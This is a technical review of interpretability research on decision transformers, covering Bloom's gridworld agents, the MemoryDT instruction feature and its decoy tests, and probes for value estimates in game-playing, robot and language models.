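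Bloom describes the head as lowering the forward score for any object ahead, but the totals for a wall and an empty square are almost equal. This fits his finding that the state embedding handles walls. The total for the goal is a larger problem, because by these weights head 1 discourages entering the goal even more than hitting an obstacle, yet the agent enters it at a request of 0.90. The direct contribution of 1.42 favors entering, and Bloom attributes goal seeking to the state embedding, but the figures for the square ahead do not show that this effect is large enough to outweigh head 1.

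The weights also suggest how the requested return could turn obstacle avoidance on and off. The requested return multiplies the return vector, so it also multiplies the part of the attention score that combines the return with the square ahead. If the published weights are for a return of 1, an obstacle changes the attention score by −1.49 when the requested return is 0.90, which moves attention to the state. When the requested return is −1, the obstacle changes the attention score by +1.65, which moves attention to the return and weakens the obstacle's effect on the forward score.

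Bloom does not make this calculation, which omits the score for the state token, and that score also affects the balance. When the requested return is 0, the change disappears, so something else would have to explain why the agent avoids obstacles there. Bloom's account of this varies, since his table of behaviours lists the agent as avoiding obstacles at 0, but his discussion of head 1 puts the threshold at about 0.2 to 0.3.

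### Removing each component

Bloom tested the roles of the two heads and the MLP by replacing each component's output with its average. Setting the outputs to zero gave similar results. He illustrated each role with one situation.

| Component removed | Situation | Probability of forward before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Goal ahead, approached from the top, request −1 | About 0 | 0.48 |
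| Head 1 | Obstacle ahead, request 0.90 | About 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Goal ahead, approached from the left, request −1 | About 0 | 0.88 |

(The caption of the MLP example mentions an obstacle, but the heading and the discussion are about the goal.)

Removing head 1 has the clearest effect, which matches the prediction from the weights. Without this head, the agent walks into the obstacle even though success is requested. Removing head 0 makes the agent's choice less certain. The probabilities are then 0.48 for forward, 0.24 for right and 0.28 for left, so the logit difference between forward and right is only log 2, or 0.69.

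Both heads suppress forward movement. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal when the requested return is low but does not push it in when the request is high. Head 1 keeps the agent away from obstacles when the request is high but does not push it into them when the request is −1. When no wall is ahead, the forward push comes largely from the state embedding, and the heads cancel it where moving forward would not match the requested return.

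The MLP strengthens this cancelling. When Bloom removed either head, the MLP's contribution against moving forward also shrank, so part of each head's effect passes through the MLP. The same dependence complicates the third ablation. The MLP receives the request only through the heads, so if it prevents the agent from entering the goal at −1 but not at 0.90, at least one head must pass it information about the request. Removing head 0 alone does not break goal avoidance from the left, so head 1 may carry the information there, or either head alone may be enough.

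A reader was surprised that the ablations separated the behaviours so cleanly, and Bloom said he was too. He saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models. He suggested measuring the separation more precisely, for example by how much the loss changes without a component, before trying to explain it. Testing each component in only one situation cannot show how often removing it changes the action, or how the removal affects the return over whole episodes.

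### Rules as the best description

Bloom summarises the network as a set of associations, much like skip-trigrams, that map a return and a feature of the state to an action. The network turns when the requested return is 0.90 and an obstacle is ahead, and also when the requested return is −1 and the goal is ahead. When a wall is ahead, it turns regardless of the requested return.

For obstacle avoidance, the model's weights and an ablation support this description, in addition to its behaviour. The attention weights show how an obstacle changes where head 1 attends, the output weights show that attending to the state lowers the forward score, and the ablation shows that the action depends on the head. No step in this path requires estimating the return that each action would bring. Bloom left activation patching to future work. Copying head 1's output from a run with a requested return of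 −1 into one with a requested return of 0.90, with the same obstacle ahead, would test whether that output carries the effect of the requested return.

The component that the network relies on to avoid the goal depends on the agent's direction of approach. It relies on head 0 when the agent comes from the top and on the MLP when the agent comes from the left. The next move has the same consequence either way, but the views differ because the room's outer wall is on opposite sides of the agent in the two cases. This suggests that the state features in the rules are often particular arrangements of squares, not general concepts such as "goal ahead".

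Rules of this kind can also appear to work for returns outside the data. When a reader asked about the Seaquest result, in which Chen and colleagues requested more than the best recorded return, Bloom replied that one of his earlier models had also seemed to extrapolate. He thought this might be coincidence, since some functions that fit the recorded returns will happen to give useful results beyond them. He would be more interested in a model that developed a qualitatively new behaviour outside the recorded range.

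Bloom's training choices made simple rules more likely. He chose settings that favoured an interpretable model, and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully so that weight decay, which penalises large weights, would favour general solutions over memorised ones. The network played well long before he could interpret it. He calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and notes that his linear methods could have missed counterexamples. The study shows that training can produce return-dependent rules, but provides little evidence of how common they are in networks that weren't trained to be interpretable.

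The later paper *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* (2025) studies a different decision transformer variant through statistics of its embeddings, such as their size and how much they overlap. These statistics describe how a network arranges information, but they do not show how a requested return leads to an action.

### Search and value in so small a network

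A search over future moves needs several stages of computation, but this network has only one attention layer followed by one MLP, whose output goes straight to the action scores. The network therefore cannot simulate moves one after another. The MLP could still store associations between familiar views and actions, such as which way around an obstacle usually works.

Bloom chose the simplest problem he thought would work, a game in which search is of little use. Obstacles move at random, the goal stays in one corner, and the behaviours in the study depend mostly on what is directly ahead. The absence of search here is therefore not evidence about whether deeper networks search on harder tasks.

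Even one layer could estimate value. An agent facing an obstacle will probably earn −1 if it moves forward, so any component that detects the obstacle also carries information about the value of moving forward. Bloom measured how components changed the preference for forward over right. He did not test whether any activation tracked expected return across different situations, or whether changing such an activation would change the move.

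The effect of head 1 apparently depends on what the user requests, but an action's value under the PPO agent's policy does not, so the head's output is a poor candidate for a plain value estimate. The state embedding is a better candidate because the network computes it without the request. But when the state is given as integer codes, the embedding can represent only quantities that are linear in those codes, apart from any dependence on the time step. The MLP could combine the codes nonlinearly. The obstacle-avoidance path works without a value estimate, but the network could still represent one elsewhere, whether or not it uses it.

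## Analysis of a three-layer decision transformer with memory

Bloom's one-layer network chose each move from the current view, with no memory of earlier views. His next decision transformer, MemoryDT, has three layers and plays a game in which the correct move depends on an object the agent saw several steps earlier. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (May 2023) describes its behaviour and some experiments on the requested return. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, October 2023) shows how the network represents the object.

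### The Memory task

In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at one end of a corridor beside an object, either a key or a ball. At the far end there is a key on one side and a ball on the other, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the starting object. Bloom and Bailey call the starting object the instruction and the other two the targets. The fastest route is four steps forward, a turn, and one more step. On this route only the first frame shows the instruction, so the network has to retrieve it from the context window when it chooses which way to turn.

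| Instruction | Left target | Right target | Turn that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

The correct turn is the exclusive or (XOR) of the instruction and the arrangement of the targets. Changing one of them reverses the correct turn and changing both leaves it the same, so knowing only one does not help to predict it.

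The requested return can also reverse the correct turn, because going to the wrong object earns 0. A higher requested return should favour a left turn in two layouts and a right turn in the other two. A return vector that always pushed towards the same turn could not produce this pattern, so the network has to combine the requested return with both facts about the objects.

According to the Farama Foundation, the reward for success follows the same formula as in Dynamic Obstacles. Bloom and Bailey put the highest possible return at 0.892, which matches the six-step route if episodes are limited to 50 steps. As in the one-layer study, the return-to-go stays constant throughout an episode.

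### One agent at two temperatures

Bloom generated the training data with a separate network, which he had trained by trial and error until it reliably solved the task. He recorded 24,000 episodes, sampling the network's actions at temperature 1 in a third of them and at temperature 5 in the rest. Temperature divides the action logits before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the choices more random. If one action's logit were 10 higher than each of the other six, the agent would take that action more than 99.9 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and about 55 per cent of the time at temperature 5. The more random episodes include failures and some recoveries, in which the agent strayed from its route and still succeeded.

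The recordings also include many useless actions. The game allows seven actions, including dropping an object and declaring the task done. The recorded agent learned to use some of the useless ones because its training rewarded some randomness.

MemoryDT has a residual stream of width 256 and eight attention heads in each layer. Its window holds 26 tokens, which are the return-to-go, state and action for nine timesteps, minus the action to be predicted. Its inputs are one-hot, so the embedding of a state is the sum of separate learned vectors for everything in view. Unlike the one-layer network, MemoryDT keeps layer normalisation, which makes it harder to split a logit difference into separate contributions.

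### Behaviour at high and low requests

Bloom used his app to see the network's preferences even in situations it normally avoids. When the requested return is 0.90, the network follows a fixed route with high confidence. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and steps forward. When the requested return is 0, it turns towards the other object. Bloom found that the network distinguishes success from failure but has not learned how the return depends on the time taken.

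The only real decision on this route is the turn at the end of the corridor. Once the agent has turned, the network goes forward in all but one case, even if it preferred the opposite turn one step earlier. If this also holds for wrong turns at a request of 0.90, it is evidence that the network does not compare the values of its options at every step, because going forward would earn 0, while turning around and walking to the other object would still earn 0.856. The evidence is not strong, because the ideal policy, like a network that compares values, would never step forward there. The data may contain too few recoveries from a wrong turn for the network to learn them.

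The exception occurs when the instruction is a key, the key is also the left target, and the requested return is about 0.90. The network's output then does not clearly favor either turn. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, and then right again to face the key. Three right turns have the same effect as one left turn, so this "look back" adds only two steps and lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856.

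When the request is 0 in the same layout, the network turns right, towards the ball, 88 per cent of the time. Bloom infers that the network does in some sense know which turn loses, and he calls its lack of a clear preference at 0.90 an apparent contradiction. The two results may be consistent under Bayes' rule. If the recorded agent sometimes looked back in this layout, right turns came before many of the successes as well as most of the failures. The ideal policy could then be evenly split at 0.90 and strongly favour right at 0. Bloom does not report whether the agent did look back.

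Away from the usual route, the network spreads probability much more evenly across actions when the requested return is 0. It also gives some probability to useless actions, which it never does when the requested return is 0.90.

### Changing every return token

To study how the request produces these differences, Bloom had to change all nine return tokens at once, because they are always equal in the training data. Since successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received, lowering only the latest token from 0.90 to 0 would mean that the agent had just earned 0.90, which would have ended the episode. Raising it from 0 to 0.90 would mean a reward of −0.90, which the game never gives. Bloom also filled the positions in the window from before the episode began with copies of the same number.

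Changing one token might also have little effect because the network reads one of the eight unchanged copies, but changing all nine together cannot show which ones it uses. Bloom thought this repetition made the model less suitable for analysis and gave it as one reason to consider other kinds of trajectory model.

He compared the attention of one head in the first layer at the two requests. At 0.90, the state and action tokens attended to the first frame, which shows the instruction, but the return tokens did not. At 0, the state tokens still attended to the first frame, while the later action and return tokens attended to the seventh return token. It is unclear why the seventh matters, since the return tokens differ at this stage only in their timestep vectors. The network predicts the action from the latest state token, and this head's attention from that token was much the same at both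 requests. The shift in attention can therefore affect the current move only through later layers, if at all.

Bloom's activation patching gave clearer results for the instruction than for the return. In the layout that triggers the look back, the logit difference between left and right was −0.066, or almost even. Switching the instruction from a key to a ball changed the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for right. Patching showed that information about the instruction moves immediately from the first frame to the latest state token.

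For the return, he compared two runs in the same layout that differed only in the request. The logit difference was −0.066 in the clean run and −5.096 in the corrupted run. Bloom describes the clean run as having a request of 0 and the corrupted run as having 0.90, but these labels appear to be swapped. A value of −0.066 matches the hesitation he reports at 0.90, and −5.096 matches the strong preference for the losing turn at 0. He measured how much of the gap each patch restored:

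restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Bloom numbers the layers from 0, so layer 1 is the middle one. Patching the output of its MLP restored 0.87 of the gap, which corresponds to moving the logit difference from −5.096 to about −0.72. Patching the output of the last layer's MLP restored nothing. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether he had made a mistake. He also noted that such interventions create combinations of activations that do not normally occur in the network, and that he had little experience interpreting them.

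The two results could both be correct. The middle MLP's contribution can reach the action scores through the residual stream without passing through the last MLP. If the last MLP adds roughly the same amount to the logit difference in both runs, patching its output will restore nothing. A mistake is still possible, and Bloom did not report a follow-up test.

Even if the figure of 0.87 is correct, it comes from an unusual layout where a right turn can be either the losing move or the start of a look back. The middle MLP may help the network switch between these two behaviours without having the same role in an ordinary choice between left and right. The result also doesn't show what the MLP computes. Its output could reflect an estimate of value, a rule that combines the request with the objects, or an inference about which agent produced the trajectory.

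### The return as a clue to the agent

Bloom describes MemoryDT as a simulator of two versions of the same agent, one careful and one erratic. The requested return partly indicates which version the network should imitate. Suppose the careful version succeeds in 98 per cent of its 8,000 episodes and the erratic version in 30 per cent of its 16,000. The careful version then accounts for 7,840 of the 12,640 successes, or 62 per cent, but only 160 of the 11,360 failures, or 1.4 per cent. A requested return of 0 is therefore strong evidence that the network should imitate the erratic version.

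The actions in the window are also evidence of the temperature. In the earlier example with a lead of 10 logits, a particular stray action is about 1,650 times as likely at temperature 5 as at temperature 1. Bloom observed that when he pushed the agent off its usual route, the network seemed to start simulating the more erratic version. This fits the diffuse choices and useless actions that appear off the route at a requested return of 0.

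An inference about the agent cannot explain everything the request does, however. Raising the temperature flattens an agent's preferences without reversing them, so the erratic version would still turn towards the correct object more often than towards the wrong one. Yet MemoryDT turns towards the wrong object when the request is 0. The ideal policy can be written as an average over the possible agents k, given the history h and the request g:

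P(a | h, g) = Σₖ P(k | h, g) · P(a | h, g, k)

The term P(k | h, g) is the probability that agent k is in control, and the requested return changes it because it is evidence of which agent is acting. The term P(a | h, g, k) describes what that agent did in episodes that ended with the requested return. When the erratic version reached a target and earned 0, it had usually taken the wrong turn, so this term can reverse the preference even when the agent's identity is certain.

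A belief about identity also differs from a value estimate. When the instruction and the left target are both keys, an agent that turns and then steps forward succeeds if it turned left and fails if it turned right. The user's request affects the probability that the careful version is in control, but not the values of the two turns under a given policy. That probability also does not indicate which turn earns more. Probability and value would still be correlated across the training data because the careful version earns higher returns, so a probe for value can give misleading results.

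An experimenter could separate these explanations by labelling every trajectory with the version that produced it and retraining the network. The request would then add no information about which version that was, so changing it would no longer affect the actions if it had worked only as a clue to the agent. If the network still turned towards the wrong object at a request of 0, the request would have to work in another way.

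Identifying a value estimate inside the network would require further experiments. The experimenter could look for activations that differ between the two versions in the same state, and for activations that differ between good and bad positions for the same version, such as facing the correct or the wrong target. Altering a representation of the version's identity should mainly make the network's choices more or less random, whereas altering estimates of how much each turn will earn should change which turn it prefers. Neither MemoryDT study includes these experiments.

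### A direction for the instruction

Bloom and Bailey had more success explaining how the network represents the instruction, which is a key or a ball. The agent usually sees this object in the square to its left in the first frame, but it can also appear elsewhere in the view, for example after an early turn or a look back. The network starts training with a separate, unrelated vector for each object in each of these squares, and nothing in the input format indicates that a key in one square means the same thing as a key in another.

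After training, many of these vectors had become similar. Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of the vectors for keys and balls in every square and found groups that shared a role in the task. They then applied principal component analysis to the group for the instruction. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two components explained 85.12 per cent of the variance. The first explained about 60 per cent and separated keys from balls regardless of their position. They call this direction the instruction feature. They could not find a clear meaning for the second component.

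The analysis covered only six vectors, by Bloom and Bailey's count, which makes the 85.12 per cent less impressive. Vectors for a key and a ball in the same square tended to point in opposite directions. If six vectors formed three exactly opposite pairs, the first two components would explain at least two-thirds of the variance, whatever the pairs represented. The later experiments are much better evidence that the network uses this direction.

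Bloom and Bailey predicted that they could reverse the instruction by adding decoys to the first frame. If the instruction was a key, they left it in place and added balls in two other squares where the instruction sometimes appears. A state's embedding is a sum, so the decoys' contributions should offset the original instruction's. For example, if the key contributed +1 along the feature and each ball contributed −0.9, the total would be −0.8, close to the −1 of a frame with a ball as the instruction.

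They tested this in all four layouts at requests of 0.892 and 0. The agent had walked to the end of the corridor and was about to turn, and only the first frame differed between runs. They measured the change in the logit difference as a share of the change produced by swapping the instruction itself. Two decoys together usually produced 0.80 to 0.90 of that change, and at most 0.92. Single decoys were less predictable. In about half the cases, each decoy had roughly half the pair's effect, but in one case with a request of 0, a decoy in one square had 0.43 of the pair's effect and a decoy in the other had only 0.03.

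The decoys might have worked by confusing the network in some other way, so Bloom and Bailey also changed the instruction feature directly in the first frame's embedding. When they plotted the logit difference against the strength of the feature, the two methods produced similar curves. The decoys shifted the feature less than a real swap did, which may explain why they had a smaller effect. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the feature entirely explains the effect of the decoys. They base this on the similarity between the curves, but the direct intervention does establish that the feature affects the choice of turn.

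The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant of the network trained on the same data. They came closer to matching the effect of a real swap than they did in the original model, and in some cases exceeded it. This shows that the feature is not an accident of one training run, but the two networks are too similar for us to conclude that very different architectures would learn it.

Reversing the feature did not always reverse the turn. It failed at a request of 0.892 when the targets were in the arrangement Bloom and Bailey label "Key-Ball", which is the arrangement that produces the look back if the label lists the left target first. Bloom's earlier figures for that arrangement show the same failure. The logit difference is −0.066 when the instruction is a key and −8.275 when it is a ball, and neither value favours left. The network therefore does not fully implement the exclusive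 or. The logit difference changed almost linearly with the feature in some layouts and followed an S-shaped curve in others, so the network may use different mechanisms in different layouts.

The instruction feature is a causal representation of a fact about the task: whether the instruction is a key or a ball. It doesn't represent the requested return, because Bloom and Bailey found it in the observation embeddings, before attention has brought in any information from the return tokens. It isn't a value estimate either, because a key instruction is no better or worse than a ball instruction. Reversing the feature changes which target matches the instruction, but not how much a match earns. The network uses the same feature to find the matching object when the requested return is high and to avoid it when the requested return is low. A value mechanism, a search, a lookup and a return-dependent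 rule would all need this information.

### The unpublished work on return

Bloom said in the October comments that the study treats the network's circuits as a black box. It identifies what the feature represents and shows that the feature matters, but does not trace how later layers combine it with the targets and the request. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, he and Bailey planned to explain this and cover the return in later posts. They mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects discrete ranges of return. Such ranges would fit a network that separates success from failure but not fast successes from slow ones. Without the experiments, readers cannot tell whether the ranges correspond to outcomes, to the two versions of the agent or to something else.

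The promised work on return does not seem to have appeared. In a later progress report on Manifund, a research funding site, Bloom says that attempts to find circuits before the October study had produced several negative results, partly because the network spreads its processing over many components. The report lists the October study and a project on how language models represent spelling, but no analysis of the return circuits. By then Bloom had moved to studying language models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into interpretable features.

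## Probing for value estimates

The circuit studies of small decision transformers traced some actions to simple rules and found a direction that represents the instruction, but they did not test whether any activation tracks expected return. A probe trained to predict values from activations can test this. Nobody seems to have published a value probe of a return-conditioned decision transformer, so the evidence comes from networks that share some of its features.

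### Models that predict return

*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2021) also describes a version of the model trained on Key-to-Door, the three-room task where only an agent with the key earns a reward at the final door. This version predicted both actions and return tokens, including the first return token, which a user would normally supply. Its predicted probability of reward changed during an episode as events made success more or less likely. It also attended to the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

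Because every return in this task is 0 or 1, the probability of reward is also the expected return. The random agent in the training data succeeded in 3.1 per cent of episodes, so an ideal model would predict 0.031 at the start of each episode. If the agent picked up the key in a quarter of episodes, the prediction would rise to 0.124 once the agent had the key and fall to 0 if the agent left the first room without the key. These predictions are state values under the behaviour policy.

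*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) describes a single network that plays 41 Atari games and also predicts returns. The main version has 200 million parameters and was trained on 4.1 billion steps, recorded while other agents were learning to play. Each step in its input consists of the screen image, followed by the return-to-go, the action and the reward. The standard decision transformer puts the return before the state, but here the screen comes first so that the network can predict the return from it.

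At test time, the network's own predictions replace the user's request. The network gives each possible return R a probability, and Lee and colleagues sample one using the log-weight

log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

where R_low and R_high are the bounds on the return and κ is 10. The network then predicts an action for the sampled return. With bounds of −20 and 100, the range in which they store returns, a return of 70 receives e⁵, or about 148, times the extra weight of a return of 10. If the network gives 70 a probability of 0.1 and 10 a probability of 0.9, the procedure picks 70 about 94 per cent of the time. If it gives 70 a probability of only 0.001, the procedure picks 70 about 13 per cent of the time.

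An estimate of return therefore influences the action in this model, but through a sampling rule that the researchers added. The network predicts the return before the action, so it needs only the distribution of returns given the state and does not have to compare actions by value. An observer could still calculate action values from the network's outputs, because those outputs include the factor P(g | s), which the standard objective leaves undetermined.

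The training task also requires the network to estimate the return from the screen alone only at the first of the window's four frames. At the other three, the input includes the earlier return tokens. Rewards are −1, 0 or 1, so each return differs from the previous one by at most 1, and the network can predict it almost perfectly by copying.

Lee and colleagues' model did better than behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. The behaviour cloning model lacked both the return input and the task of predicting returns, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Each model was also trained only once.

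Both studies show that a transformer can learn to estimate return when its loss penalises wrong estimates. The standard decision transformer's loss has no such penalty, and the earlier two-task example showed that its ideal outputs can be identical in two tasks even when the action with the higher value differs between them. So evidence about what it learns has to come from networks trained only to predict actions.

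### Move values in Connect Four

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, trained transformers on records of Connect Four games, then probed them for the values behind the players' moves. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The networks learned to predict the next move from the moves so far, without seeing any return, reward or result. Their training objective is close to a decision transformer's, but they receive no requested return.

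Two kinds of artificial player produced about a million games each. The first used deep Q-learning, which learns action values by bootstrapping. The researchers trained nine pairs of these players for a million games each and kept about the last 111,000 from each pair. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 100 simulations before each move and chose the column with the highest win rate.

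The researchers wrote the games in two formats, as lists of columns and as lists of exact squares. They trained three networks for each combination of player and format, 12 in all, each with eight layers and a residual stream of width 512. For every probe, they took a random point in each of many games and recorded the activation E from which the network predicts the next move. They trained each probe to predict the player's values for all seven columns, counting a full column as 0. The linear probe computes WE, and the non-linear one computes W₁ ReLU(W₂E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

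The table shows the mean squared error of the probes.

| Player and format | Probe | After layer 1 | Best layer | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, squares | Linear | 0.0419 | 0.0269 | 1.41 |
| Tree search, squares | Non-linear | 0.0411 | 0.0189 | 1.43 |
| Tree search, columns | Linear | 0.0420 | 0.0261 | 1.41 |
| Tree search, columns | Non-linear | 0.0416 | 0.0195 | 1.43 |
| Q-learning, squares | Linear | 528.6 | 466.1 | 1,306.6 |
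| Q-learning, squares | Non-linear | 514.0 | 327.2 | 1,224.5 |
| Q-learning, columns | Linear | 496.2 | 461.4 | 1,306.6 |
| Q-learning, columns | Non-linear | 493.5 | 340.8 | 1,224.5 |

Tree-search values lie between 0 and 1. If the error is an average over the columns, the non-linear probe on lists of squares is typically off by about 0.20 after layer 1 and 0.14 at the best layer. The Q-learning values have a much larger scale, so their errors are not comparable with the others.

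Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that the networks represent the players' values, and they suggest that the representation may be non-linear because the non-linear probes had lower error. But each non-linear probe has about 266,000 weights and was trained on about 543,000 positions, so it could have learned to compute part of the value itself from a representation of the board.

### A puzzle in the best-move results

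The researchers also checked how often the column with the highest predicted value was the player's true best move. For the tree-search players, the layer-1 probes were wrong 3.46 per cent of the time, against about 82 per cent for probes given random inputs. Probes on deeper layers mostly did worse. At layer 8, the linear probe's error was 9.6 per cent on lists of squares and 6.8 per cent on lists of columns. For the Q-learning players, the error rose from between 30 and 39 per cent at layer 1 to between 40 and 47 per cent at layer 8.

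The best move therefore becomes harder to read at the depths where the squared error improves. Chen, Ma and colleagues use an example to explain how the two measures can disagree. One probe may get every value nearly right but swap the top two moves, while another may pick the right move but misjudge the rest.

The layer-1 figure, 3.46 per cent, is harder to explain. It is the same for both kinds of probe and both formats and barely varies between networks, which suggests that all these probes gave the same answers. They can't all have predicted the same column every time, because a column holds only six discs and a game lasts at least seven moves. The accuracy is also surprising, because a search with only 100 simulations gives noisy win rates and could easily choose different moves if run twice from the same balanced position.

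One possible cause is an indexing error that paired each position with the values used to choose the move just played. The best move would then usually be the last move in the input. A layer-1 probe could read that move directly, and deeper layers might gradually overwrite it. This is only a guess, since the paper describes pairing each position with the values used to choose the next move, but the alignment is worth checking before relying on either measure.

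### Baselines that would make the result clearer

For the random-input baseline, Chen, Ma and colleagues drew every entry of the input vector from a normal distribution with mean 0. They expected a probe trained on these vectors to learn at least the average of the values. The linear probe, as printed, cannot do this because it has no bias term. When the inputs average zero, its outputs also average zero for any W, so the best it can do is make W very small and always predict about zero. Trained activations usually have a non-zero average, which lets the same formula produce a typical value for each column.

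The size of the baseline error fits this explanation. If the error is an average over the columns, 1.41 is worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of at most 1. If it is a sum, always predicting zero would give about 1.42 when typical values are near 0.45. Either way, a probe could close much of the gap between 1.41 and 0.027 by learning each column's usual value, without any information about the current position.

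A probe that always predicts the average for each column would measure that contribution. Adding a bias term is simple, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) include one in their probes of a robot policy in *Progress Probes $P^2$*. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) divides each probe error by the average squared size of its target, so that always predicting zero would score 1. It also probes the raw input as a control for the hidden layers.

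An untrained network with the same architecture would show how much a probe can read from the input after random weights have mixed it. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, used this control with a transformer that predicts actions in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. One version saw the initial layout and the actions but no intermediate layouts, except the last layout before success in half of its training examples. The table shows how well a probe could recover the current layout, alongside two baselines. The location score is accuracy and the others are mean average precision, all in percent.

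| Target | Trained network | Untrained network | Repeating the initial layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 99.5 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| Object types on the whole board | 64.4 | 24.4 | 82.2 |
| Object types next to the agent | 75.2 | 47.8 | 39.8 |

Training clearly helped the network represent the agent's location. For the whole board, repeating the initial layout does better than the trained network, though the trained network does much better than the untrained one. Using only one of these baselines would have missed part of this result.

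In Connect Four, the most useful comparison would be a probe with the same number of weights that receives the raw board. It would show how much of the value a probe of that size can compute from the position alone. The list of moves determines the board exactly, so deeper layers could assemble the position from it, which could make value easier to read even if the network never calculates it. Part of the target also requires no evaluation, because full columns have a value of 0 by definition and a network that predicts legal moves has to track which columns are full.

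A probe for column values could also succeed partly by detecting the predicted move. The tree-search player always chooses the column with the highest value, and the network learns to predict that choice. If the values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an activation that represents only "column 4 is likely" would help a probe assign the highest value to column 4. Testing whether the probe can order the other six columns, after controlling for the network's predicted probabilities, would reduce this problem. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between rankings but leave this for later work.

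They also did not test whether changing the activations would change the predicted moves. The probes thus give some evidence that the networks contain information about value, but no evidence that the networks use it.

### Quantities that resemble value

Many simpler quantities correlate with value. When the only reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode, the discounted value with n steps remaining is γⁿ, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A network that tracks time may therefore appear to estimate value.

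Bhardwaj and colleagues probed for such a quantity in a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to predict progress, measured as 1 − t/T, the share of the episode remaining at step t. To detect failures, they subtracted the share that would normally remain at that step from the probe's prediction and looked for runs that had fallen behind.

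In simulation, this measure separated failed from successful runs with a score of 0.788, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that tracked only elapsed time would stay on schedule, so the result suggests that the activations carry more than elapsed time. But failed runs can last longer, and the amount subtracted keeps falling with time, so run length could contribute to the score. Even a perfect progress signal could come from recognising stages of the task without estimating the chance of success.

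*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) controls for time more directly. It reports that probes could predict value-like targets, based on the eventual outcome, from robot policies trained only to imitate actions. The probes still worked when comparing examples from the same task at the same timestep. The result also held for vision and vision-language networks that do not choose robot actions, which suggests that some of the information comes from recognising promising scenes. The paper does not claim that the policies contain a value function whose estimates are consistent from one step to the next.

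The same study used the probe to choose among actions that one policy had sampled. The success rate rose from 26.7 to 44.3 per cent on a plate-pushing task and also improved on a wine-rack task, but stayed about the same on a drawer task. The policy's activations evidently contained useful information that its usual way of choosing actions did not fully use. A decision transformer could likewise contain a value estimate that a probe can read but that has little effect on the model's actions.

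The choice of discount can make a probe look better than it is. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies a transformer that learns new tasks from the experience in its context window. A probe for the value under the best policy had its lowest error at γ = 0.4. With that discount, a reward of 1 is worth 0.4 one step away, 0.16 two steps away and 0.064 three steps away. The values are nearly flat beyond the first two steps, so the probe mainly has to detect whether a reward is close. The paper concludes that such a discount is not useful for a value function.

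*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes another quantity that probes may pick up instead of value. The paper trains probes on a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, to predict the output of the network's own value component. It suggests that the probes were probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which almost fully determines the value in this game. The network does produce value estimates, but a probe that predicts them from elsewhere in the network could be reading the length of the intended route.

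The way a probe is fitted can also make it appear to find a value estimate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a linear value function to language models' activations so that it explains the actions the models chose. This is useful for studying what an agent's choices seem to favour. It would be circular as a test of whether a decision transformer estimates return, because any activation that predicts the action could supply the supposed value. For that test, the probe has to be fitted to measured returns.

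### Value signals in language models

Some work on language models goes further than probing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B small tasks as text that included its rewards so far. In the main task, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. It often learned the best sequence over 30 episodes, and its choices fit a simulated Q-learning agent better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

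The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. Some of the resulting features correlated with action values, and others with the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The temporal-difference error is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the previous estimate. It is positive when events turn out better than expected. In the main task, the feature that best matched this error was in the 34th of 80 blocks, with a correlation of 0.58.

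Setting this feature to zero made Llama perform worse and act less like a Q-learning agent. Setting the block's least correlated feature to zero did not make Llama act less like one. This is evidence that the model uses the first feature, but removing a rarely active feature would also make little difference, so a control feature with similar activity would make the comparison stronger.

Demircan and colleagues also asked Llama to predict the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. When they replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones but kept the moves the same, Llama's predictions became worse, so it was using the rewards as well as repeating patterns of movement. The method would suit decision transformers, but the finding does not directly apply to them, because Llama had to learn which actions were good from the rewards in its prompt, whereas a decision transformer can store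 a link between return and action in its weights.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, used a linear probe to estimate language models' expected reward as they answered questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a question was the model's chance of answering it correctly. The probe used the model's activations before and after its reasoning, and measures of its uncertainty. On a set of mathematics questions, the probe's predictions for a four-billion-parameter model correlated more closely with the true success rate than those of a separate value network about as large as the model.

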